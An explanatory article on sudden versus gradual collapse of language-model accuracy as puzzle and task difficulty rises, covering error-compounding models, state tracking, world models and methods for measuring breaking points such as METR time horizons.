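# Sudden and gradual failure of AI models on problems of rising difficulty, and what it shows about their internal representations

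## What it means for a model to fail suddenly or gradually

Language models solve easy versions of many problems but fail on harder versions. In some experiments, accuracy stays near perfect and then drops to almost zero within one or two steps of difficulty, while in others it declines gradually. Researchers disagree about what this difference shows.

Much of the research uses the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and n disks of different sizes. The disks start stacked on the first peg in order of size, with the largest at the bottom, and the player has to move the whole stack to the third peg. The player may move only one disk at a time, taking it from the top of a peg, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one.

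An experimenter gives a model these rules and asks for the full list of moves with three disks, then with four, five and more. A short program checks each list by replaying the moves. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical checker. It rejects the whole answer at the first move that names a disk not on top of its peg or puts a disk on a smaller one, no matter how many correct moves came before. It passes the answer only if every disk ends up on the third peg.

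The number of moves required grows quickly with the number of disks. To free the largest disk, the player must first move the n − 1 smaller disks to the middle peg. The player then moves the largest disk once and moves the smaller disks again to put them on top of it. If M(n) is the fewest moves for n disks, then M(n) = 2M(n − 1) + 1, and since a single disk takes one move, M(n) = 2^n − 1. The number of legal positions grows even faster. Each disk can sit on any of the three pegs, and size fixes the order within a peg, so there are 3^n positions, or 27 with three disks and 59,049 with ten. Adding disks doesn't change the rules and hardly lengthens the question.

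The *difficulty parameter* is the number an experimenter raises to make one kind of problem harder, which here is the number of disks. The *accuracy curve* plots the share of problems solved against the difficulty parameter. The percentages below are made up to show the two shapes.

| Disks | Fewest moves | Sudden failure | Gradual failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 100% | 97% |
| 4 | 15 | 100% | 92% |
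| 5 | 31 | 99% | 85% |
| 6 | 63 | 98% | 76% |
| 7 | 127 | 95% | 65% |
| 8 | 255 | 6% | 53% |
| 9 | 511 | 0% | 41% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0% | 29% |

The third column shows a *collapse*, which is a large drop in accuracy, usually to near zero, over a small rise in difficulty. Its *breaking point*, the difficulty at which accuracy drops, is eight disks by any reasonable rule. The fourth column has no obvious breaking point, though an experimenter could pick one, such as the first level below 50%. How steep a drop looks also depends on how difficulty is measured. Each extra disk doubles the length of the answer, so a drop that looks sudden when plotted against the number of disks looks less steep when plotted against the number of moves.

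Real models produce curves like the one in the third column. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested seven models on algebra problems with increasing numbers of branches. All seven stayed at 100% from 2 branches through 12, then dropped sharply between 15 and 25. Accuracy dropped at the same point for a model with 8 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) as for one with 235 billion.

### State tracking and world models

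Suppose a model has written forty moves of a Tower of Hanoi solution. To choose move 41 based on the current position, it has to determine which disk is on top of each peg. The prompt gives only the starting position, so unless the model has also written out the current position, it has to work that out from the moves so far.

*State tracking* means keeping a correct account of a situation while a series of actions changes it. Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu (2026), in *The Topological Trouble With Transformers*, write it as s_t = f(s_{t−1}, x_t), where s_t, the state after step t, depends on the previous state s_{t−1} and the new input x_t. They distinguish it from looking something up in earlier text, which current language models do very well. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) gives following a conversation, finding a route, reasoning about code and playing games as examples of tasks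 that need state tracking.

A *world model* is a representation of a problem's objects, rules and current state that a system can use to predict and act. For Hanoi, it would include the contents of each peg and the rule about sizes, and a system could use it to work out where a move leads before making it. Definitions vary. The survey *World Models* (2026) reserves the term for an internal model that predicts how an environment changes over time and in response to actions. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) uses a less demanding definition, under which a network contains a world model if some simple function can read the state of the world from its internal activity, whether or not the network can simulate what an action would do. The paper adds conditions to keep the definition from being trivial, one of which is that no equally simple function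 can read the same state directly from the input. For the world model to count as causal, the network's output must also depend on it.

Li and colleagues say that perfect accuracy does not establish that a program has a world model. Their example is a program that predicts every tic-tac-toe position from a lookup table of move sequences. It never errs, but it seems unhelpful to say that it has a model of the game.

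A system can also solve the Tower of Hanoi without tracking the disks. In the shortest solution, the smallest disk moves on every odd-numbered move, the next smallest on moves 2, 6, 10 and so on, and each disk always moves around the pegs in one direction. A program can therefore print a correct list of moves for ten disks by doing arithmetic on the move number, without recording what is on any peg. Failure isn't clear evidence that a system lost track of the disks, because one that tracks them correctly can still misprint one move in a thousand.

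### Three things people call a model's representation

The claim that a model "lost track" of a problem could be about the text the model wrote, a record in some outside memory, or the activity inside the network, and each requires a different measurement.

The text is the easiest to inspect, especially with a *reasoning model*, a language model trained to write out a long chain of intermediate thinking before it answers. OpenAI's o1 (2024) was the first. On a Hanoi problem, such a model may list what is on each peg after every move, and an experimenter can check each line. But the text may not show how the model reached its answer. Barez, Wu and colleagues argue in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2025) that written rationales can mislead and are neither necessary nor sufficient for trust. In an experiment described in Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*,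 Subbarao Kambhampati's laboratory at Arizona State University replaced a model's correct reasoning text with wrong or irrelevant text and found no loss of performance on a formal reasoning task.

A correct written state can also go unused. Mozer and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Thinking, a Google reasoning model, to think of a number between 1 and 100 and to answer guesses with "higher" or "lower". Its written thinking settled on 42, and it correctly answered "lower" to a guess of 60. The next guess was 42, and the model answered "lower" again. The number was in the text available to the model, so nothing had gone missing. (Mozer and colleagues note that developers may have trained other models to avoid this particular slip.)

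An external memory is a record that software keeps outside the network and feeds back in at each step. It is common in *agents*, systems in which a language model carries out a task through a series of actions. In *World-Model Collapse as a Phase Transition*, Song and Cai (2026) built an agent that calls the model twice at each step. The first call reads the record and picks an action, and the second rewrites the record based on what happened. A simulator holds the true state, so they could compare the record with it at every step.

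*MAGMA-Bench* (2026) paired two copies of a small open model, gpt-oss-20b, with one writing the record and the other using it to choose actions. The pair did worse than a single copy working from the full history. But when the second copy was given a correct record instead, it did better than the single copy. So the model could use an accurate record but had trouble producing one.

In *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*, Su, Marques and colleagues (2025) let a language model play the Tower of Hanoi one move at a time and showed it the resulting position after each move. Its performance still collapsed, and at no higher difficulty than without this setup. Because the model was shown the position at every step, losing track of it cannot be the whole explanation for the collapse on this puzzle.

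The third candidate is the network's *activations*, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. Because nobody can read a Hanoi position off these numbers by eye, researchers train a *probe*, a simple classifier that predicts a fact, such as the position of a piece, from the activations. *Structured Decoding of World States from Language Model Representations* (2026) applies this method to short stories about people who move around and carry things. A simulator supplies the true location of every person and object after each sentence, and the probes are trained to predict these locations from the activations of a language model whose parameters stay fixed.

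A model may not hold a complete state of the problem that could be recovered from its internal representations. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) describes two ways a model could process a text about objects moving between boxes. It may update a full picture of all the boxes as it reads, or it may wait for a question about one box and only then combine the information relevant to that box. Both methods can produce the right answer. A model that uses the second has no running picture of the whole problem, so it would be odd to explain its errors as the breakdown of one.

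### The question, and why it matters for testing

The failures discussed here occur when the model stays fixed and the problem gets harder. Two other sudden changes in AI systems are easy to confuse with a collapse, and Song and Cai treat both as separate lines of work. Some abilities, called emergent abilities, appear abruptly as developers build larger models. Others appear abruptly during the training of a single model, as in grokking, where a network memorises its training examples and much later begins to solve new ones.

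How suddenly a model fails might show whether it has a coherent internal model of the problem, has none, or has one that works only up to a limit. Li and colleagues allow for a version of the last possibility, "local" world models that hold for some inputs and not for others, and suspect that general-purpose systems contain nothing stronger. They are discussing differences in subject matter, but the idea also applies to difficulty, since a network might represent a five-disk puzzle soundly and a nine-disk puzzle not at all.

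Researchers interpret collapse in opposite ways. Utsho and colleagues see it as a sign that the model matches patterns instead of reasoning algorithmically, while Song and Cai think the agent does maintain a representation of the world but has overloaded it. Accuracy on whole problems is not enough to show which interpretation is right. As Song and Cai point out, an agent may lose track of the true state before it makes its first illegal move, and a final score records neither event. Researchers have therefore also measured errors at single steps and examined written records and activations.

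The shape of a model's accuracy curve matters to anyone deciding whether the model is fit for use, whatever causes that shape. In the invented curves above, on a test that stops at six disks, the model that fails suddenly averages 99% and the one that fails gradually averages about 88%, so a buyer would choose the first. But at eight disks, the first solves 6% of problems and the second solves 53%. Likewise, a test that stopped at 12 branches would have given all seven models in *Beyond Accuracy* a perfect score without showing how they performed on slightly harder problems.

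Widely used tests have had this flaw. NLGraph, a benchmark of questions about graphs (networks of points and links), includes a "hard" set on which two reasoning models of early 2025, o3-mini and DeepSeek R1, scored 99% and 96%. In *Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't*, Rameshkumar, Huang and colleagues (2025) measured the difficulty of these questions by their lookahead, the number of rounds of outward search needed to identify the right first step on a path. The graphs were large, but their expected lookahead was at most about 1.8. When the team generated problems with lookaheads from 2 to 800, accuracy dropped abruptly.

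They also measured real collections of graphs and proofs, and found that the models can handle most cases but are liable to fail on a long tail of harder ones. A tester who samples typical cases will therefore mostly miss the sudden drop in performance, though an occasional user with an unusually long problem will encounter it.

A tester can at least extrapolate from a steady decline. Scores of 97, 92, 85 and 76% already suggest that the model will struggle with eight disks. The forecast can still be too optimistic, because a gradual decline may end in a sudden collapse. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reported this pattern for reasoning models on puzzles.

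Extrapolating from easier problems can also underestimate a model's accuracy on harder ones. In *GraphNIAH* (2026), a test of questions about large real-world graphs, GPT-5.6 Luna and the Qwen3.5 models fell from 63–66% to 39–48% as question depth went from 4 to 8. Accuracy then levelled off at 34–42% through depth 32, whereas a straight line through the first two points would have predicted almost zero by depth 16. Guessing may account for some of the accuracy at greater depths, because the test includes yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions.

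## What different accounts predict about the shape of failure

A model that makes occasional slips will fail more often on long problems than on short ones, even if its grasp of the problem never changes. Occasional slips are a simpler explanation for such failures than a lost or missing world model, so it helps to work out what accuracy curve slips would produce.

### A constant chance of error

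The *per-step error* is the chance that a model gets one step wrong, given that the steps before it were right. The *constant-error model* assumes that every step has the same independent chance of error and that the model never repairs an error. If p is the chance of getting a step right, the chance of getting two right is p × p, and for a solution of L steps

success = p^L.

The *horizon length* is the number of steps at which the chance of finishing without error falls to a chosen level s, usually 50%. Setting p^L = s and taking logarithms of both sides gives L × ln(p) = ln(s), so

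L = ln(s) / ln(p).

A model that gets 99% of steps right has a 50% horizon of 69 steps, and one that gets 99.9% right has a 50% horizon of 693 steps. When per-step accuracy p is close to 1, the 50% horizon is roughly 0.693 / (1 − p), so cutting the error rate by a factor of ten makes the horizon ten times longer. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use this to argue that tests of short tasks can hide progress, because an improvement from 99% to 99.9% barely changes the score on a test of single steps.

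The argument became well known in 2023 as a criticism of language models. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, presented it in slides and a tweet. *Contra LeCun on “Autoregressive LLMs are doomed”* describes his version and disputes it. LeCun's steps were tokens, the pieces of text that a model writes one at a time. If each token has a chance e of taking the answer permanently off course, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)^n, which approaches zero as n grows. *Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023) derived related results for a model that applies an imperfect function many times, either in parallel or to its own output. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra and asks whether errors in real systems are independent and impossible to correct.

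Some kinds of error correction don't change the shape of the curve. Suppose a model gets 1% of steps wrong but corrects nine in ten of those errors before going on. Its effective error rate is 0.1% per step, so the task length at which it succeeds half the time rises from 69 steps to 693, but success still declines exponentially with length.

The constant-error model has no threshold, but it can still produce what looks like a cliff. The table gives the success rate at p = 0.999 on the Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping. In Checker Jumping, n red and n blue checkers start at opposite ends of a row, with one empty cell between them, and have to swap sides. Red checkers move only right and blue checkers move only left, either by sliding into the empty cell or by jumping over one checker of the other colour. The shortest solution takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves.

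| n | Hanoi moves | Hanoi success | Checker Jumping moves | Checker Jumping success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 97% | 35 | 97% |
| 8 | 255 | 77% | 80 | 92% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36% | 120 | 89% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 1.7% | 168 | 85% |

At n = 5, the model's accuracy is about the same on both puzzles. By n = 12, it almost never solves the Tower of Hanoi but still solves Checker Jumping 85% of the time, and its accuracy on Checker Jumping doesn't fall below 50% until there are 26 checkers on each side. The model is equally reliable on each move in both puzzles. The curves differ because the length of the Tower of Hanoi solution doubles each time n increases by one, while the length of the Checker Jumping solution grows with the square of n.

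Suppose a model has the same probability p of getting each move right in the Tower of Hanoi. An extra disk takes the solution from L moves to 2L + 1, so a success rate of x becomes px², which is about x² if p is close to 1. Starting from 77% at eight disks, the success rate falls to 60%, 36%, 13% and then 1.7% as disks are added. The drop from x to x² is largest when x is 50%, so one more disk can lower the success rate by at most about 25 percentage points. The invented sudden failure in the previous section, from 95% to 6% with one extra disk, is far too steep to come from a constant error rate.

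That limit depends on how far apart the tested lengths are. A test using only 10, 100 and 1,000 steps could show accuracy dropping by almost 70 points between two neighbouring lengths, from 77% to 8%, with no change in the error rate per step (p would be about 0.975).

Some data do look like constant error. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) compared three curves for the success of AI agents as tasks grew longer: a straight line, a threshold, and the geometric decline that constant error predicts. The geometric curve did best in 28 of the 36 combinations of model and task, judged by AIC, a standard score that balances closeness of fit against the number of adjustable parameters. The rest had a threshold or cliff, with strong models staying near perfect up to a critical length.

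Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the same idea to real software and research tasks, which don't divide neatly into steps. He used data from METR, a research organisation that measures the length of a task by how long people take to do it. Ord assumed a constant chance of failure for each minute of human time, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-hour task has a 25% chance of completing a two-hour task. This fitted the data about as well as METR's own curve, with one adjustable number instead of two. It also predicts that the task length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time should be 0.32 times the length at which it succeeds 50% of the time. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, METR estimated these lengths at 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise.

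### When the error rate is not constant

The per-step error may rise as a solution goes on. Suppose it starts at 0.1% and grows by 0.001 percentage points with every move, so that it reaches about 1.1% by move 1,023. In general, if the error at step i is a + bi, and these errors are small, then

success ≈ exp(−aL − bL(L + 1)/2).

The exponent now contains a term in L², which matters little when L is small but dominates as L grows. With five disks, the model succeeds 96% of the time, compared with 97% under constant error. Its success rate is 56% with eight disks, 16% with nine, and 0.2% with ten, compared with 36% for ten disks under constant error. The 40-point drop from eight disks to nine is larger than constant error can produce.

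Sinha and colleagues propose one mechanism that could cause such a rise. Models learn to continue text in a way that fits what came before, so mistakes already in a transcript may make further mistakes more likely. A long text may also be harder for a model to use, even without mistakes.

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, derive a plateau followed by a fall from a different mechanism. They attribute the errors to attention, the part of the network that determines how much each earlier token contributes to the next one. Each contribution is slightly off, and these deviations add up over the length of the input. The model writes a wrong token only when the total crosses a threshold. Because the tokens in these tasks come from a small set, such as the ten digits, the deviations tend to point the same way instead of cancelling out.

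Their formula has two adjustable numbers, a noise rate r and a number q that counts the directions in which an error could plausibly go. When q is 2 it reduces to

accuracy = 1 − exp(−1/(rc²)),

where c is the length of the task. With r = 0.0001, accuracy is 98% at length 50, 63% at 100, 22% at 200 and 6% at 400. Raju and Netrapalli tested the general formula on eight tasks and three reasoning models, with about 200,000 prompts. It fitted well in almost every case, while the constant-error formula did not.

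The curve did not fit at all for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, on ordinary addition. Raju and Netrapalli suspect that the model used different methods for numbers of different lengths. When they made it follow one written procedure, its accuracy fitted the curve. If they are right, accuracy could drop or recover at almost any difficulty when a model changes method.

A fixed capacity can produce a much sharper break, but the size of the drop depends on what information the model loses. A hypothetical model that can track eight Tower of Hanoi disks, and gets 99.99% of moves right when it has every disk's position, solves the eight-disk puzzle 97% of the time. With nine disks, it has no record of one disk and must choose randomly between two pegs whenever that disk moves. If the missing disk is the sixth smallest, it moves eight times in the solution, and the chance of choosing correctly every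 time is 0.4%. If the missing disk is the largest, it moves only once, and the model still succeeds in nearly half of its attempts.

The limit may also vary between attempts. If the model can track at most seven, eight, nine or ten disks, with equal probability, and always succeeds within its limit, its accuracy will decline steadily even though on each attempt it either can track all the disks or can't. It will solve 100% of puzzles with seven disks, 75% with eight, 50% with nine, 25% with ten and none with eleven.

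Larger problems may also contain a kind of step that smaller ones lack. In a small graph, every wrong turn might reach a dead end within two links, so searching two links ahead is enough. A larger graph might contain a junction where the wrong branch runs for twenty links before it ends. Suppose a model solves 95% of problems at one level, and every problem at the next level contains one step of a new kind that the model gets right one time in twenty. Accuracy drops to about 5%, although the model is as reliable as before on all the other steps. If the share of problems containing the hard step instead rises slowly from level to level, accuracy declines gradually.

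The per-step error may fall, too. In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, withdrew the constant-rate hypothesis after Gus Hamilton fitted a more flexible curve, the Weibull, to METR's data:

success = exp(−(t/λ)^k).

Here t is the length of the task and λ sets the scale. The failure rate is constant when k is 1, falls as the task goes on when k is below 1, and rises when k is above 1. Hamilton estimated k at around 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. At twice the 50% horizon, the success rate is 25% if k is 1, 35% if k is 0.6, and 6% if k is 2.

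But the error rate can appear to fall when easy and hard tasks are mixed. Suppose a model gets 99.9% of steps right on half of its tasks and 99% on the other half, and these rates stay constant throughout each task. On tasks of 69 steps, it succeeds 72% of the time overall. A single constant error rate fitted to that figure would predict 3.5% success at 693 steps, but the model succeeds 25% of the time, because most of its successes on long tasks come from the easy half. Ord mentioned this effect in a footnote in 2025.

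Zhao (2026) proved in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that if tasks of the same length can differ in difficulty, a fitted k of 0.6 is compatible with any true k of 0.6 or more, including values above 1. So we can't tell from Hamilton's estimates whether an agent's failure rate falls, stays the same or rises during a task. More data of the same kind wouldn't help, because all of these possibilities produce exactly the same curve.

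*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks for AI agents, lists as an open question whether any general theory can predict reliability on such tasks.

### From the curve to the representation

Utsho and colleagues see collapse as a sign of pattern matching. They expect a model that reasons algorithmically to decline gradually and keep its intermediate states consistent. A model that matches patterns should collapse and contradict itself from one intermediate state to the next, and its success on one kind of puzzle should not carry over to others.

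Utsho and colleagues' expectation about the curve fits poorly with the arithmetic in the same paper. They write the chance of success as p^L for both the Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping, and add that for Hanoi this leads to a sharp collapse once the solution is too long for the model to track the state. But the formula has no term for a limit on state tracking. With p = 0.999, it gives both the rapid fall on Hanoi and the gentle decline on Checker Jumping in the table above, so anyone judging by the curve alone might conclude that the same model matches patterns on Hanoi and reasons on Checker Jumping.

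Ordinary computer programs provide clearer counterexamples. A correct Hanoi program might build the full list of moves in memory before printing it. If each move takes 8 bytes and the program has one gigabyte (2^30 bytes) for the list, it solves every puzzle with up to 27 disks and none with 28 or more, although it follows the right algorithm throughout.

A lookup table can fail just as abruptly. One that stores the standard solutions for up to eight disks solves the eight-disk puzzle and fails at nine, as Utsho and colleagues would expect of pattern matching. But a table can also fail gradually. Suppose the puzzle may start from any legal position, and the table can hold solutions for 10,000 starting positions at each size. It then solves all 6,561 positions with eight disks, 51% of the 19,683 positions with nine, 17% with ten, and 6% with eleven. This decline is smoother than many real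 models show, even though it involves no reasoning.

So an abrupt drop can come from a correct algorithm, and a gradual drop can come from pure memorisation. The other signs that Utsho and colleagues list, contradictory intermediate states and poor transfer between puzzles, are more useful than the shape of the drop. For example, the memory-limited program would never give contradictory positions for a disk.

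Song and Cai's overload explanation rests partly on the steepness of the drop. They reason that accumulating small errors should make success decline fairly smoothly, whereas a small increase in difficulty could cause a large drop when an agent is near the limit of how much of the world state it can maintain. The Tower of Hanoi gives this argument some support. A constant error rate per move can't lower a model's accuracy by more than about 25 points when one disk is added, so a larger drop does show that something else is contributing.

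A sudden drop in accuracy doesn't show that a limited world state caused it. The program that runs out of memory lacks room for its list of moves, but it has ample room for the current position of 28 disks, which takes only 28 numbers. The lookup table has no world state to overload. A rising error rate or a single hard step would also produce drops of more than 25 points. A smooth decline doesn't rule out Song and Cai's explanation, because a capacity limit that varies between attempts can produce a gradual curve. Song and Cai describe the boundaries they found as properties of the particular models and agent software they tested, not as universal capacity limits.

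On the constant-error account, a drop in accuracy may have nothing to do with representation. A model that tracks every disk correctly but misprints one move in a thousand solves only 1.7% of twelve-disk puzzles. Sinha and colleagues similarly distinguish planning the steps from carrying them out, which they call execution. They point out that models in the Tower of Hanoi experiments often follow the correct plan for many moves before going wrong, and conclude that the failures are in execution.

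Raju and Netrapalli support this view with a Tower of Hanoi experiment in which they gave the model instructions for solving the puzzle, including a rule for finding which disk to move from the binary form of the move number. They always used ten disks, asked for only the first c moves, and relabelled the disks at random so that the model couldn't recite a memorised answer. Accuracy still collapsed when c was large.

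This is good evidence that finding a plan isn't the only difficulty. It is weaker evidence about state tracking, because a model can follow the rule for choosing a disk and still lose track of which peg the disk is on. The close fit of Raju and Netrapalli's curve isn't decisive either, because other mechanisms also produce a plateau and then a fall. Within their own theory, they found that a version with uncorrelated deviations fitted about as well as one with correlated deviations, and they preferred the correlated version partly because its numbers were easier to interpret.

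"Execution" also covers more than one kind of failure, and these can include failures of representation. A model carrying out a plan has to keep track of the current state, and it may do that badly. When Sinha and colleagues gave models a running total to maintain, the models did worse than when they only had to look up numbers or add pairs of them.

### Observations that would separate the accounts

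An experimenter can learn a lot from where the first error falls. Under constant error at p = 0.999, about 9.5% of the attempts still correct at the start of any block of 100 moves fail within that block. If the error rate rises, this share grows. In the capacity example, where the model loses the sixth smallest of nine disks, almost every attempt is correct through move 31. Half then fail at move 32, when that disk first moves, and half of the rest fail at move 96, when it moves again. A hard step would also concentrate failures in one place.

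A related test puts the same moves inside a larger problem. The first 31 moves of the shortest eleven-disk solution are exactly the shortest five-disk solution. If the error rate per move is constant, a model with p = 0.999 should get all 31 right 97% of the time in either puzzle. If the model tries to track every disk but can track only eight, it may make errors in these moves with eleven disks but not with five.

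Zhao ran a test like this on chains of simple arithmetic with Qwen3-8B, a small open reasoning model. The model got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 attempts when the task had 24 steps, but in 573 of 800 when the same steps began a 48-step task. A per-step error rate that is the same in short and long tasks can't explain that difference.

Repeated attempts at the same problem separate random slips from a fixed limit on which problems a system can handle. In the lookup-table example with nine disks, the system always solves 51% of starting positions and never solves the others. A model that slips at random might also score 51%, but it would solve each position on about half of its attempts, and two attempts at the same position would both succeed only about a quarter of the time. Repeated attempts don't show what the limit is on, because any fixed limit would produce the same all-or-nothing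 pattern as the table.

Zhao uses repeated attempts to get the information that a single accuracy curve lacks. If the error rate is constant within each task, two attempts at a task of L steps involve as many chances to fail as one attempt at a task of 2L steps. The share of tasks solved on both attempts at length L should then equal the share solved on a single attempt at length 2L, even if some tasks are much easier than others. If the error rate rises during a task, both short attempts will succeed more often than the one long attempt. The comparison assumes that the steps in long tasks are no harder than those in short tasks, an assumption that failed in Zhao's arithmetic experiment.

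Experimenters can also vary the number of steps separately from the number of items a model must track. In the running-total task, the state is one number however long the task gets, so a limit on how many items a model can track can't explain a decline. Song and Cai increased the size of the state while keeping the maximum number of steps fixed. Raju and Netrapalli's Hanoi experiment separates the two only partly. The number of disks stays at ten, but the sixth smallest first moves on move 32 and the seventh on move 64, so a longer list of moves also involves more disks.

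A more direct test is to give the model something it may lack. If the model fails because it loses track of the state, supplying the correct state at every step should prevent the failures. Su and colleagues tried this on the Tower of Hanoi, and it did not prevent the collapse. Likewise, supplying the answer to a suspected hard step should restore accuracy if that step is the cause, but make almost no difference if the errors are slips spread over hundreds of moves.

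Song and Cai's account also predicts that an agent's record of the world should go wrong before its actions do. This tests the account better than the steepness of the curve does, but an agent with a constant error rate can also pass. Suppose the part of the agent that updates the record makes a mistake in 1% of its updates, and the part that chooses actions is perfect whenever the record is correct. The record will always fail first, but success will still decline smoothly, as 0.99^L over L updates. To distinguish this from a capacity limit, an experimenter would have to measure how often a single update goes wrong, starting from a correct record, at several sizes of state. If the agent has a capacity limit, that error rate should jump at the size where its success collapses.

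## How a breaking point is measured

A model's breaking point is the difficulty at which its success collapses. Researchers use several rules to read this point off the accuracy curve, and the rules can give different breaking points for the same results.

### The rules in use

Utsho and colleagues use the steepest point of the curve. If Acc(x) is the accuracy at difficulty x, their breaking point is

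x* = the x at which |dAcc/dx| is largest.

Difficulty usually comes in whole numbers, so in practice this rule places the breaking point at the level with the biggest drop from the level before. The invented sudden curve in the opening section drops by 89 points at eight disks, so its breaking point is eight. But every declining curve has a steepest point, so the rule returns a breaking point even when the decline is gradual. The invented gradual curve never loses more than 12 points per disk, yet it has three breaking points, because the drops at eight, nine and ten disks are equal.

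Another rule is to choose a level of accuracy s, such as 50%, and take the first difficulty at which accuracy is lower:

x_s = the smallest x with Acc(x) < s.

This puts the sudden failure at eight disks and the gradual one at nine. These thresholds are close, but a threshold doesn't measure how steeply performance falls. The first model drops from 95% to 6% at its breaking point, and the second from 53% to 41%.

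If success decays steadily with the number of steps, one number can describe the whole curve. Ramezanali, Vazifeh and Santi (2025), in *seqBench*, asked models to find routes through mazes with locked doors, and fitted

success = exp(−L/L0),

where L is the number of actions in the correct route. L0 is the length at which success has fallen to 1/e, or about 37%. This is the constant-error model in another form, with L0 = −1/ln(p). For Gemini 2.5 Flash they estimated L0 at 85.7, which corresponds to an error rate of 1.2% per step and a 50% horizon of 59 steps.

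L0 can't show how sudden a failure is either, because the formula fixes the shape of the curve in advance. Ramezanali and colleagues checked the shape by plotting success on a logarithmic scale, where exponential decay becomes a straight line, and the lines were roughly straight. But their fitting method favours that result. They fitted a line to the logarithms of the success rates, then fitted it again with weights based on the inverse square of each point's distance from the first line, so the points that departed most from exponential decay counted least. Zero also has no logarithm, so the fit can't include a level at which the model never succeeds without some adjustment.

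A fitted S-shaped curve has separate numbers for threshold and steepness. Psychophysics, the study of how sensations depend on physical stimuli, has long used such curves, for example to describe how often a listener detects a tone as it gets louder. For accuracy that falls with difficulty, the logistic version is

success = 1 / (1 + exp(β(x − x50))),

where x50 is the difficulty at which the model succeeds half the time and β sets the slope. Drawing this curve through the two points on either side of 50% gives x50 = 7.5 and β = 5.7 for the sudden failure, and x50 = 8.2 and β = 0.5 for the gradual one. The thresholds differ by less than one disk, but the slopes differ by a factor of about 12.

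Psychophysicists often add a guess rate g, the chance of being right by luck, and a lapse rate e, the chance of slipping up on something easy. If S(x) is the S-shaped curve, then

success = g + (1 − g − e) × S(x).

Without the lapse rate, a few careless errors on easy problems can make the fitted slope much too shallow.

Song and Cai build a minimum drop into the definition. Their breaking point is the smallest tested x that meets three conditions, where x⁻ is the tested level just before x:

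Acc(x⁻) ≥ b, Acc(x) ≤ a, and Acc(x⁻) − Acc(x) ≥ d.

With b = 80%, a = 20% and d = 30 points, for instance, the sudden curve breaks at eight disks and the gradual curve has no breaking point. But some of Song and Cai's published estimates must come from a different calculation. They put the transition for Claude Haiku 4.5 at 14.04 items to track, and this definition can only give one of the whole numbers they tested. They attribute the estimates to a threshold-crossing criterion, which locates a drop without measuring how steep it is.

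### METR's time horizons

The best-known use of an S-shaped curve in AI testing is METR's. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the method, which takes the time t that skilled people need for a task as its difficulty and fits a logistic curve to the logarithm of t. This is equivalent to

success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where h is the 50% horizon. The task length at which an agent succeeds with probability s is then h × (1/s − 1)^(1/β), so the 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β). An agent with h = 60 minutes and β = 1 has an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, close to METR's figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. With β = 4, its 80% horizon would be 42 minutes. The gap between the two horizons therefore measures how suddenly success falls.

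METR's data don't determine the slope well. METR (2026) found that its software had penalised steep slopes by mistake, which made every curve too shallow. Fixing this in March 2026 lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. When METR also altered the data for Claude Opus 4.6 so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 and its 80% horizon almost doubled. The 50% horizon fell even though the model passed more tasks, because the curve no longer had to be shallow enough to fit a few failures on easy ones.

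METR compared about a dozen ways of fitting the curve, including one with a lapse rate of 0.5%. A logistic curve with one slope shared by all models best predicted results on tasks left out of the fit. Estimating a separate slope for each model added more noise than information, so these data are weak evidence about whether one model fails more suddenly than another.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, kept the shared slope but let the data determine how human time translates into difficulty. Their simpler version is

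ln(success / (1 − success)) = α − β f(log₂ t),

where α is the ability of the AI system and f can be any smooth curve that never falls. Fitted to 26 systems and 228 tasks, f is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Raising a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

By May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warned that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable with the existing tasks. METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), in November. It adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Nguyen and Fithian had pointed out that f could become flat or steep again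 for longer tasks.

### How many trials a drop needs

An observed drop may be partly luck. Song and Cai test whether the true drop between two neighbouring levels exceeds 30 percentage points. If p1 and p2 are the observed success rates in n1 and n2 trials, they calculate

T = (p1 − p2 − 0.30) / √(q1(1 − q1)/n1 + q2(1 − q2)/n2).

Here q1 and q2 are the pair of rates exactly 30 points apart that best fits the results. The numerator is how far the observed drop exceeds 30 points, and the denominator is how much this excess would typically vary by chance. The drop passes at the 1% level if T is above 2.33.

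Suppose success falls from 90% to 40% with 100 trials at each level. The best-fitting pair is 82.7% and 52.7%, T is 3.2, and the drop passes the test easily. With 25 trials per level, the nearest possible results are 23 and 10 successes (92% and 40%). This drop is slightly larger, but T is only 1.8, so it fails. A fall from 90% to 40% narrowly fails with 50 trials per level and passes with 60.

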